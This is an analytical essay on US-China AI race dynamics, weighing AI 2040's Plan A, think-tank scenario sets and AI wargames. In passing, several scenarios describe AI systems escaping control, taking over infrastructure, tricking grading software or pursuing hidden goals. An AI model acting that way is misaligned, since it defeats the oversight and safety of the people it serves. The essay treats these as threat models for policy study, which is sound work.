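*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the 10% is substantially uncertain and that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. Another reader feared that somebody would discover a far more efficient kind of AI that needed few chips, and wanted to restrict the publication of research, which is the opposite of what the plan proposes. A reply in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* said that such leaps have rarely come from groups with much less computing power than the leaders.

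Kokotajlo argues more generally that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, today's companies could get there within months. Anyone who expects the hidden project to succeed should therefore worry even more about the present race. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to Plan D, but it does not show that Plan A would hold.

A cheat could also disguise dangerous training as harmless research inside a declared data centre. Kokotajlo relies on rival companies and outside scientists to spot what a few government inspectors might miss. A reader noted that the plan admits in a footnote that a cheat could hide research in the published logs.

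### Mutually assured compute destruction

A country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because the world would have far more chips. If the deal collapsed then, everyone could be in more danger than if it had never existed. AI 2040's plan therefore gives each side the means to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

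Under one method, a kill switch, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Under the other, the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival's troops could reach them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the processors before the troops arrived. He would use both methods, because politicians may distrust a technical device that someone could hack.

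The idea is close to MAIM, except that each side formally agrees in advance to leave its new data centres exposed. A co-author of MAIM complained in the launch discussion that the plan did not cite it, and the AI Futures Project promised to add a footnote.

If the kill switch works nine times in ten, the earlier sabotage game implies that a state should use it as long as its own loss from doing so, *K*, is below 0.54. Any loss above 0.03 would deter the other country from breaking the deal, and losing its new data centres would surely be a larger loss than that.

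However, *K* now includes the punishing state's own new data centres, which its rival would destroy in return. Kokotajlo expects this loss to be large at first and to grow as economies depend more on AI. Tom Davidson, whose objection came up in the interview, argues that deterrence would be weaker than it is with nuclear weapons. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, but a country whose rival cheats on the deal can still protect its economy by doing nothing.

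Kokotajlo replies that the economic harm is deliberate. If destruction did little harm, governments would threaten it over tariffs, and he wants them to use it only against something they fear more than economic ruin. But governments may not know how dangerous a rival's project is. If a state sees a one-in-five chance that the project is a real threat, the greatest harm it should accept falls from 0.54 to about 0.11.

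Kokotajlo describes how the slowdown might go wrong. A new American president favours faster AI, and companies say they have a safe route to superintelligence. Other countries doubt this but are not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States calls their bluff. He considers this outcome better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

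Exposed data centres might also tempt a government to strike first, if the strike would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Kill switches largely remove this temptation, because China could still withhold its codes after losing its own new chips. But if the two countries destroyed each other's new data centres, both would fall back on the chips they had in 2029, when the United States had more. The United States would therefore have less to fear from a collapse of the deal, and China might suspect it of planning one.

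The host countries would also gain power, since they could seize the data centres. Kokotajlo sees this as a reason for them to agree to host them, but expects long arguments about who may destroy what. Another reader objected that Mongolia's electricity grid could supply only a couple of the largest training runs. The authors answered that the builders would add power stations too.

### Whether China would sign

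Alexander argues that China has reason to agree because it shares American worries about disruption and loss of control, and because it is losing the race and would do better with an enforced tie. In the earlier example of a long American lead, China's expected payoff was −0.07 from racing and 0.5 from mutual restraint.

Kokotajlo doubts that China's leaders see it this way yet. He thinks they probably do not take loss of control very seriously and expect to overtake the United States in the long run. He says they will probably not want a deal while they believe both things. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and their chance of winning a safe race at 70%, their expected payoff from racing would be 0.53, slightly more than from mutual restraint, and they would be in deadlock.

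He thinks two things might change their minds. More incidents in which AI escapes its makers' control might frighten them, or they might realise that America's advantage in chips will last until superintelligence arrives. The second would be enough by itself, because it would lower their expected payoff from a race even if they thought AI was safe.

A reader in the launch discussion objected that AI 2040 treats China as a single actor. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but might reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would make the decision. The reply was that losing the race to superintelligence would put those leaders in greater danger of losing their power or even their lives. That is a strong reason to sign only if they expect to lose soon.

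Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that fear of being overtaken is only part of China's motivation. The Party considers technological self-reliance essential to the security of its rule and uses AI to strengthen the state. Chips that stop working without an American code would be hard to reconcile with self-reliance. Friedman thinks the plan simplifies American politics just as much.

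### The odds

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to Russian roulette. He gives no comparable figure for each of the other plans, but thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continued.

A 15% risk makes mutual restraint less attractive than the earlier tables assumed, lowering R in the worked model from 0.5 to 0.275. If racing carries a 50% risk whether one state races or both do, T is 0, P is −0.25 and S is −0.5. This is an assurance game, and a government would need to be at least 48% sure of the other's restraint to choose restraint itself, compared with 33% if restraint carried no risk. The case for Plan A depends on the difference between the two risks, because a leader who thought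 racing was no more dangerous than the plan would put T at 0.7 and prefer to race.

AI 2040's greatest worry is that regulators could approve an AI they wrongly believed was safe, even if no one cheated. This is most likely in the first years, when regulators would have the least experience. Kokotajlo replies that every plan for building superintelligence has this problem and that the alternatives give regulators less time and information. He suggests that anyone who finds the danger unacceptable should support Plan S.

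### Disputes, surveillance and collapse

The plan has no court or formal procedure for settling disputes. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company developing AI that learns continually on the job, which might make existing alignment methods useless. If Beijing approved the work and Washington thought it dangerous, the two governments would "yell at each other", bargain and perhaps impose tariffs. Washington could threaten to destroy China's new data centres, but Beijing might not believe the threat. Kokotajlo hopes a more formal process run by experts would develop over time.

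A reader in the launch discussion imagined a less dramatic failure, in which an Indian company publishes too little about a new training method. America's regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it responds, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Nobody thinks this is worth a diplomatic dispute, so the regulators let it pass. A month later there are signs that the method may make AI more inclined to scheme, and the president needs still more time to get other leaders to agree on a response. The reader doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, but had more confidence in regulators' ability to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

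The story also shows a kind of cheating that the game leaves out. T and S describe a clear choice between racing and restraint, but a country could cheat through many small steps, each too minor to justify the penalty. Larger penalties would not help much, because nobody would want to impose them for a violation as small as a missing paragraph.

Critics also fear surveillance and the concentration of power. Inspectors would watch data centres and economic zones, and governments could decide which AI was safe enough to build. Reliable lie detectors could help a dictator find disloyal officials. Kokotajlo answers that the plan creates no global regulator, protects the privacy of customers and exposes any secret agenda that a company or president trains into an AI. He would let many companies in different countries make lie detectors, so that voters could demand that politicians use them. He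 argues that a ban might leave the technology only in the hands of the powerful. This answer works best where voters can make such demands, and Friedman warns that inside China, AI could concentrate still more power in the Party-state.

A war over Taiwan or a change of president could end the deal, regardless of what happened in AI. Kokotajlo ranks such a collapse as the second most worrying failure. He thinks that if governments then destroyed the new data centres, the world would be no worse off than if there had been no deal, and probably better off because of what researchers had learned. If they did not, the extra chips could make an intelligence explosion much faster.

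Davidson's solution is to limit the growth of computing power and allow more progress in algorithms. A country that abandoned the deal would then have to spend years building data centres before it could go at full speed. That would lower T without requiring anyone to carry out a costly threat. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but lists several reasons for preferring his own version:

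- Governments can destroy chips but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm.
- New kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones.
- A safe design might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one.
- More chips would bring faster economic growth.

The choice depends partly on whether governments would really destroy the chips. The AI 2040 version preserves more of the benefits if they would, but Davidson's is safer if they would not.

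### Starting with American regulation

Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He credits feedback from several people for the change, and has some sympathy with the critic Richard Ngo's argument that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than rivalry does. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever China does. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise says it may be good to start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement later.

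Timing is part of the reason not to wait for China before slowing down. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but the deal in the story starts in 2029. A president who waited for China could still be negotiating when an intelligence explosion began. The AI Futures Project believes the government could make companies slow down today with little preparation.

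One possible rule would make the leading companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. Kokotajlo estimates that they now use perhaps half for research, and that the rule would slow progress by about 25% to 50%. Officials could enforce it without understanding the research, since they would only need to see roughly what each data centre was doing.

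Kokotajlo expects China to catch up only a little if America slows down, because Chinese companies copy American ideas, train their models on the output of American ones and probably benefit from espionage. If half of China's progress came from America in these ways, halving American progress would reduce China's by a quarter. The American lead would still shrink, but more slowly than if China made all its own discoveries.

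Regulating first would also give China evidence of American intentions. A president who has already slowed American companies has given something up, unlike one who proposes mutual restraint while they race ahead, and this should raise China's confidence that the United States would keep a deal. But regulating first could also weaken China's reason to sign, since China would already be getting part of the benefit. Kokotajlo would therefore open talks at the same time as regulating and ask China to agree to similar limits within about four weeks.

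## Sets of alternative futures from think tanks

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* each follow one story in detail, but some think tanks have written sets of futures. They pick a few conditions that could turn out either way, combine them, and describe who gains in each combination, as MIRI's researchers did on a small scale with their four scenarios. Governments can then look for policies that would work in several futures. The conditions that matter most for the game between states are how many actors develop AGI and what the winner can do with it.

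### Centralisation in RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, treat the centralisation of AGI development as perhaps the most important factor. They combine two degrees of centralisation with four outcomes:

| Outcome | One actor leads | Several actors race closely |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | The New '90s | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads |
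| Its adversaries gain power | Authoritarian Advantage | Cold War 2 |
| Both lose power | The AGI Coup | The Wild Frontier |
| AGI development halts | Mushroom Cloud Computing | The Corked Bottle |

The RAND team revised the scenarios after interviewing 26 experts, and chose them for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. The table has no row for a future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain in proportion. The team thought one side would usually gain more, and covered this case in the first two rows.

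The New '90s comes closest to giving the winner a decisive strategic advantage. AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries reach AGI more than a year after the United States and take years longer to put it to use. The United States decides who gets access to the best AI, and its adversaries are too weak to challenge it.

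In Authoritarian Advantage, China comes out ahead mainly because it uses AGI more effectively. It sells surveillance technology abroad and replaces low-skilled workers with robots, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. The United States could lose in this way even if it reached AGI first. In The AGI Coup, companies and armies hand more and more work to AIs that then take control, so whoever reached AGI first loses too.

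A lead is less decisive when several actors have AGI. In the future led by democracies, America and its allies pull ahead, but China develops AGI too and defences keep pace with new weapons. Cold War 2 ends in rough parity, which the RAND team counts as a gain for China because America loses its edge. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is so cheap that companies, criminals and political radicals all have it, and governments struggle to cope.

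The degree of centralisation does not determine whether the leading state gains a decisive advantage, or what a state loses by coming second. A state could be the only one with AGI and gain little more than faster economic growth. Several states could also be in a close race in which a two-month lead is enough to dominate the others, as the characters in *AI 2027* believe.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to ordinary competition

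The New '90s and the future led by democracies both favour the United States, but differ on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. If it does, a country that falls behind may be unable to resist the leader; otherwise, it can protect itself and still enjoy much of the economic benefit.

The worked model can isolate this difference. Winning is again worth 1, mutual restraint 0.5 and catastrophe −1, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% whether one state races or both do. The only change is in the value of coming second, which rises from 0 to 0.6:

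| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is decisive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is not decisive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 | Deadlock |

Racing is the best choice in both rows. In the second, both states prefer the race even to enforceable mutual restraint, just as two countries with competing car industries would usually rather compete than both stop making cars. This game is formally called deadlock, but here it describes ordinary competition. A state that holds back while its rival races ends up only 0.06 worse off than under mutual restraint, compared with 0.6 when winning is decisive.

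The change happens once coming second is worth more than a third as much as winning, but it also depends on AI being fairly safe. If coming second is still worth 0.6 and the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 17%, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because both states would gain from stopping together. The RAND team's hopeful future assumes that policymakers and developers can keep AGI reliable, which the team calls a significant assumption.

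The United States also depends much less on its allies in The New '90s than in RAND's other story. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether technical leadership brings any geopolitical advantage, since following closely behind might be enough.

### If AI progress stalls

The Centre for Future Generations bases its five scenarios on centralisation and the speed of AI progress. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes each scenario year by year and gives it two endings.

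In the Plateau scenario, companies run out of high-quality training data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. A trade war between the United States and China makes data centres more expensive, and investors lose interest. By early 2027, officials and defence analysts have concluded that AI will not provide a decisive military edge. Both countries still pay for AI-driven cyber capabilities, but these are one priority among many.

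In Plateau, the race fades without a treaty because winning is worth less. If the value of winning in the worked model fell from 1 to 0.6, a state should race against a restrained rival only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 6%, down from 25%. Weaker AI would probably be less dangerous too, so states might keep competing, but with less at stake. In the scenario, AI progress stalls in 2026. That did not happen, though progress could still stall before AI becomes decisive.

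The two endings depend on the result of a final, enormous training run by a fictional company, FrontierAI. In "A Bright Winter" the new model disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap and useful AI keeps spreading. In "Decentralised Mayhem" the run succeeds, and rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn its methods. Within four months another American company releases the weights of a comparable model. By December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments.

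FrontierAI's victory is therefore far from decisive. The main threat comes from hackers whom no government fully controls, and the United States, the European Union and China all ban the open publication of large models. Yet leading powers often ignore attacks on their rivals. Each government benefits from keeping dangerous models away from criminals at home, so the bans do not show that governments would also restrain their own AI programmes.

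In the Big AI scenario, American control of the chip supply keeps China behind, but much of the power goes to a few American companies. In the ending called "Silicon Blackmail", those companies control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. This is a decisive win for the companies rather than the United States, but it would count as an American victory in a table with two states as the only players. The set also includes futures with geopolitical competition and with a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. One state would be most likely to gain a decisive advantage if progress were fast and development highly centralised.

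### Danger before AGI or from the race itself

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on what makes the period before AGI dangerous. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help.

Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which governments do not know what their rivals' AI can do or how those rivals intend to use it, and so might miscalculate and start a conflict. She thinks a faster, more open race could be safer because it would shorten this period and give governments a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage thinks the race itself is the danger, because competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He expected AI to be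 able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and to make cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons much easier.

A rough calculation illustrates the difference between them. If each year of uncertainty brings a 3% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war is 74% over ten years and 91% over three. A three-year race would then be safer than a cautious ten-year path unless speed added more than a 19% chance of catastrophe. But if racing made governments more secretive and raised the yearly chance of war to 9%, an added catastrophe risk of just over 2% would make the race more dangerous. The collection's editors likewise think the answer probably depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely.

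James Fearon, one of the contributors, argues that AGI would neither make a disarming first strike against a nuclear power reliable nor provide a perfect defence. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the American lead in The New '90s would bring wealth and influence but would not let Washington dictate terms to Beijing. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

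Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike might still attack first. Frelinger and Mueller say that expectations would also drive an all-out race, because states would expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The two rows of the worked example could therefore describe how two governments see the same technology.

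Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. If it worked, governments would know more about each other's military AI without having to race, which would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps. But the cartel would do little about a superintelligence that a company built for civilian use.

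### Four phases of competition

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four phases instead of alternative end states:

- Both the United States and China are pursuing AGI.
- One of them is on the cusp of it.
- One has it and the other does not.
- Both have it.

A decisive advantage is most likely while only one country has AGI, but Stokes argues that dominance would not follow automatically. The country would have to turn its AGI into wealth, power and influence, and AGI would have to do valuable work at a lower cost than the alternatives. Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political effects. Loss of control could leave the leading country worse off than its rival.

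Most of the scenarios that consider sabotage expect China to fall behind. Stokes also plans for the United States falling behind. He recommends that Washington run an exercise to work out what would justify blocking a Chinese AGI project and how to do it, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that the options include strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes also suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

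These proposals are hard to reconcile with his doubts about dominance. In the earlier sabotage game, a state with an even chance of restoring parity should accept a loss of up to 0.3 to try. If winning is not decisive, as in the second row of the worked example, that limit falls to 0.03. A strike that risked war with a nuclear power would be far worse than coming second. The exercise could still be useful if it led officials to examine what they thought they would lose.

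CNAS also recommends talks with China about AGI and better ways to track the inputs and performance of advanced AI. Tracking matters because the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, which would make false alarms more likely. The report concludes that Washington should manage the tension between rivalry and coordination instead of choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

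### Getting from one future to another

Most of RAND's futures are end states, with little explanation of how the world reaches them. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident prompts the United States, China and other leading countries to sign a treaty restricting AGI. MIRI's drafters and the AI Futures Project found agreement between Washington and Beijing one of the hardest steps to explain, but the RAND story covers it in a few sentences. The two governments then secretly break the treaty and keep developing AGI, so development has only slowed, although the table lists it as halted. The RAND team calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which fits the cheating but doesn't explain why both governments signed or why neither has openly withdrawn.

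The Centre for Future Generations describes more of the intermediate steps, but the main turning point in Plateau is whether a training run succeeds, which no government decides. Governments do make a strategic decision later, when they refuse to restrict open models. European countries rely on these models for public services and have few strong AI companies of their own, so they have a reason to accept the risk.

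Export controls on chips have different effects in two of the scenarios. In The New '90s, they may be one reason that China falls behind and America dominates. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, they help persuade Chinese leaders that they must act, perhaps by threatening Taiwan, before they fall behind permanently. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor under American economic pressure. They note that China's nuclear weapons and trade ties might make it more cautious than Japan was, but do not say how large an American lead it would tolerate. The scenarios leave out the steps that would make one future more likely than the other, which an official considering tighter controls would need to know.

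A set of futures can also leave out conditions that would change the result. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three disagreements: how far AI will progress, how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each would produce eight combinations, not counting centralisation or the risk of losing control. The RAND futures assume that AGI will be transformative and mention copying mainly as an uncertainty within individual scenarios.

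The RAND team chose its futures for their impact, so the set includes no probabilities for weighing a policy that helps in one future and harms in another. Suppose tighter controls would either raise the American payoff from 0.5 to 1 by securing dominance or lower it to −1 by provoking a catastrophic war. They would be worth adopting only if dominance were more than three times as likely as war.

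## Wargames and tabletop exercises

In a wargame, players make the decisions for each government that an author would make in a written scenario. In a tabletop exercise, the players talk through a crisis while a facilitator tells them how events unfold. RAND, the creators of a game called Intelligence Rising, and the AI Futures Project have all run exercises about advanced AI many times. RAND scripts China's actions, while the other two let players choose them.

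### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

By October 2025 RAND had run its Day After AGI exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The exercises aim to prepare officials for crises, and RAND does not present the results as predictions. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier exercise in the same format, run six times in the first half of 1995, about a conflict with Iran that threatened Saudi Arabia. RAND had already used the method for crises involving the spread of nuclear weapons.

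*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which ten to 16 players take part without preparation. They usually act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what it means for the United States and advise the president on how to respond. A second briefing adds a new development, usually a bad one, and they advise the president again. RAND's analysts then search the notes for the judgements the advice depended on, and for the plans and tools the players wished they had.

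RAND writes both briefings beforehand, so the players' advice cannot provoke or calm China. The exercises therefore show only how one side might reply to a move that RAND has chosen for its rival, and they cannot reveal an equilibrium. Root's formal models include both sides' replies, but he had to assume the payoffs.

### Two Moonshots

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. American intelligence agencies first tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

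Players had to judge whether to believe either claim, since a Chinese target date is only a plan and a company that wants support has a reason to exaggerate. Players also defined AGI differently, which changed how much time they thought they had to act. They often proposed speeding up American companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them sensitive or even classified data.

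Players disagreed about how far to go in opposing China, partly because they disagreed about what coming first would bring. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

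The other disagreement was about safety. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

In the worked model, these disagreements are about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe, so players who heard the same briefing could be playing different games.

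Advice to speed up does not show which game a player has in mind, because China is already racing in the script and racing is the best reply to that in every game except chicken. A wish for an entente is more informative, since a player in deadlock would not want one. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, the facilitator would have to ask what the players would do if they were sure China had stopped.

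The order of the briefings may matter too. Players hear about the Chinese programme before the American company's claim, which encourages them to see the company as a competitor in a race. If they heard the company's claim first, they might spend longer asking whether its AI was safe.

### Crises with an unknown or shared enemy

In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators blame AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

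Before the players knew who was behind the attack, they favoured responses that were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks, which they could hardly ask for while mobilising against it.

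The right response depends on who the culprit is. For a rough calculation, suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and the choice is between mobilising against China and cooperating with it. The right response is worth 1 in either case, mobilising against an innocent China is worth −3, and cooperating with a guilty one is worth −1. Mobilising is then better only if the chance that China did it exceeds two thirds. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold falls to a half. Two officials who agree on the evidence could therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

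Players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might have been compromised. After the second briefing attributed the attack to rogue AI, all four groups said they would need international cooperation, including with China. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for such an emergency. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

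Governments could adopt the back channel now. The agreement about cooperation is weaker evidence, because the script stipulates that no state is behind the attack. In a real crisis, Beijing might suspect Washington of lying, or of having lost control of its own AI. Each government might also wait for the other to shut down its systems first. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have answered a call.

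About two thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The other 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom took part in the same run. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how AI policy specialists reason than of how a president's advisers would.

Players in a third scenario, Viral Uplift, faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. The players disagreed about whether AI merely added to existing biological threats or changed them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also debated which acts should trigger retaliation.

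Their highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases. A government could want this whichever game it was playing with China, because early warning of a pandemic is useful both in a race and under a treaty. The choice between restricting models and pursuing dangerous groups matters more for the race, because restrictions might slow American companies and action against terrorists need not.

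### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2017, mainly to teach people about the risks of advanced AI. Typically, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows which AI advances depend on others. Teams commit to their moves before they know the others' moves, and may keep some secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's budget, its scores for soft, military and cyber power, and sometimes dice. The most advanced level of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Each team has its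 own victory conditions, but all the teams can lose together.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game and write the study. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the games. A fourth author gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder, then led a session where the three compared and grouped their conclusions. The results are therefore stories that recurred across games, mostly without counts of how often. The facilitators acknowledge that they may have pushed games in particular directions.

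The companies usually ended up racing each other. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Companies tended to side with their home governments, and teams stole each other's AI secrets. Often, more than one team reached the most advanced AI in the final turn.

The rules helped to produce several of the patterns that the study reports:

| Pattern | What players did | What the rules or facilitator contributed |
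|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace regulators | Governments reacted to problems after they appeared | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| Agreements break down | Usually at least one party cheated | The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to cheat |
| China nationalises companies more easily | American teams often settled for partnerships | American attempts had to pass extra checks |
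| New American presidents disrupt agreements | Players changed policy to suit the new president's party | Dice, adjusted for events, decided an election every four years |

A pattern in a game's results can be realistic even if it comes from the rules. Congress and the courts really could obstruct an American nationalisation, for example. But when the designers build that obstacle into the rules, we learn nothing new from seeing it in the results. We learn more from how the players respond to it, such as when those playing the American government offer a company favourable regulation in return for its cooperation.

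### Why no team waited

The facilitators never saw a team delay its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though they explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost every game. This is striking because many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on them.

The scoring may explain part of it. A team loses whether it comes second or destroys the world, so for a player who cares only about winning the game, catastrophe is no worse than defeat. In the worked model, C, the gap between losing and catastrophe, is then zero. If mutual restraint is worth 0.5, racing alone is the better choice up to a 50% risk of catastrophe, compared with 25% when C is 1. If the players also thought restraint was worth no more than losing, racing would be the better choice at any risk short of certainty.

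The exercise also has a last turn, which removes one reason for restraint. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, a country holds back partly because cheating would lose it future cooperation, but an afternoon's game leaves no future cooperation to lose after the last turn. According to the study, hurried negotiations at the end usually failed to satisfy both states, and parties broke agreements in the closing minutes.

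Other rules encourage restraint. If several teams deploy the most advanced AI, each rolls separately for safety, and one failed roll means a bad ending for everyone. If each roll has a 30% chance of failing, two teams deploying raises the chance of disaster to 51%. Players who were thinking about survival therefore had good reason to agree that at most one team would deploy. The rule assumes that a second racer adds a lot of danger, which Conitzer thought was uncertain.

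In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the developers have become more concerned about this. The attacks support MAIM's prediction that a state facing defeat will resort to sabotage, but fear of sabotage did not stop the leaders in those games from going ahead.

However, players are likely to attack more readily than governments would, because they risk only a bad result in a game. In the earlier sabotage game, a state with an even chance of success should attack only if its own loss would be below 0.3. A president would have to include the possible destruction of cities in that loss.

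The facilitators concluded that good outcomes often require an agreement that protects the independence of both democratic and undemocratic states, whoever wins. Such an agreement would raise S, the payoff for a state that holds back while its rival races, and so give the loser less reason to attack. But the facilitators could not say what would make the winner honor the agreement. Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference has the same weakness.

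Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. These portrayals are evidence of how the players imagined China. Twenty-one of the 43 games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China. Over the years the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western states kept their independence.

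### A race in Paris

*The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published by TIME in August 2025, describes a game of Intelligence Rising that its reporter watched in Paris. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

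Human-level AI was within reach in the game's 2027, but no team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned that a catastrophe was now only a matter of time, but that the teams might have a chance if they worked together. They kept racing, and one team eventually deployed a powerful AI without being sure it was safe. The AI escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

The players chose to block the exports, neglect safety and deploy the AI, but the moderator judged how the export ban affected Taiwan, and the rules assume that very powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous. A designer who thought AI was easy to control could have made the same decisions end well. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to feel how quickly things could go wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the ending as a forecast.

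The moderator's warnings pushed the players towards a deal, but the players ignored the warnings. This suggests that knowing about a shared danger may not be enough to produce a deal when each team distrusts the others. The result fits either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, though the players may simply have found racing more fun.

### When only one government is worried

The AI Futures Project's exercises, some of which helped shape *AI 2027*, also include a player who acts as the AI. In one version, that player draws the AI's goals at random from a set that includes obeying people, pursuing its own aims and mixtures of the two. The other players do not know at first whether they can trust the AI, and a pause can give them time to find out.

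One player has described two of these games. In a game similar to Plan A of *AI 2040*, a competent American president who feared AI takeover led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, "Optimal China", the players made the Chinese government competent, afraid of AI takeover and determined to prevent American dominance. The American government and companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

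The player attributes this to China having little to offer. The United States had far more computing power and could expect to win a race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover, so it saw no need for a treaty. In the game where an American president proposed the pause, China would otherwise have lost the race, so it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

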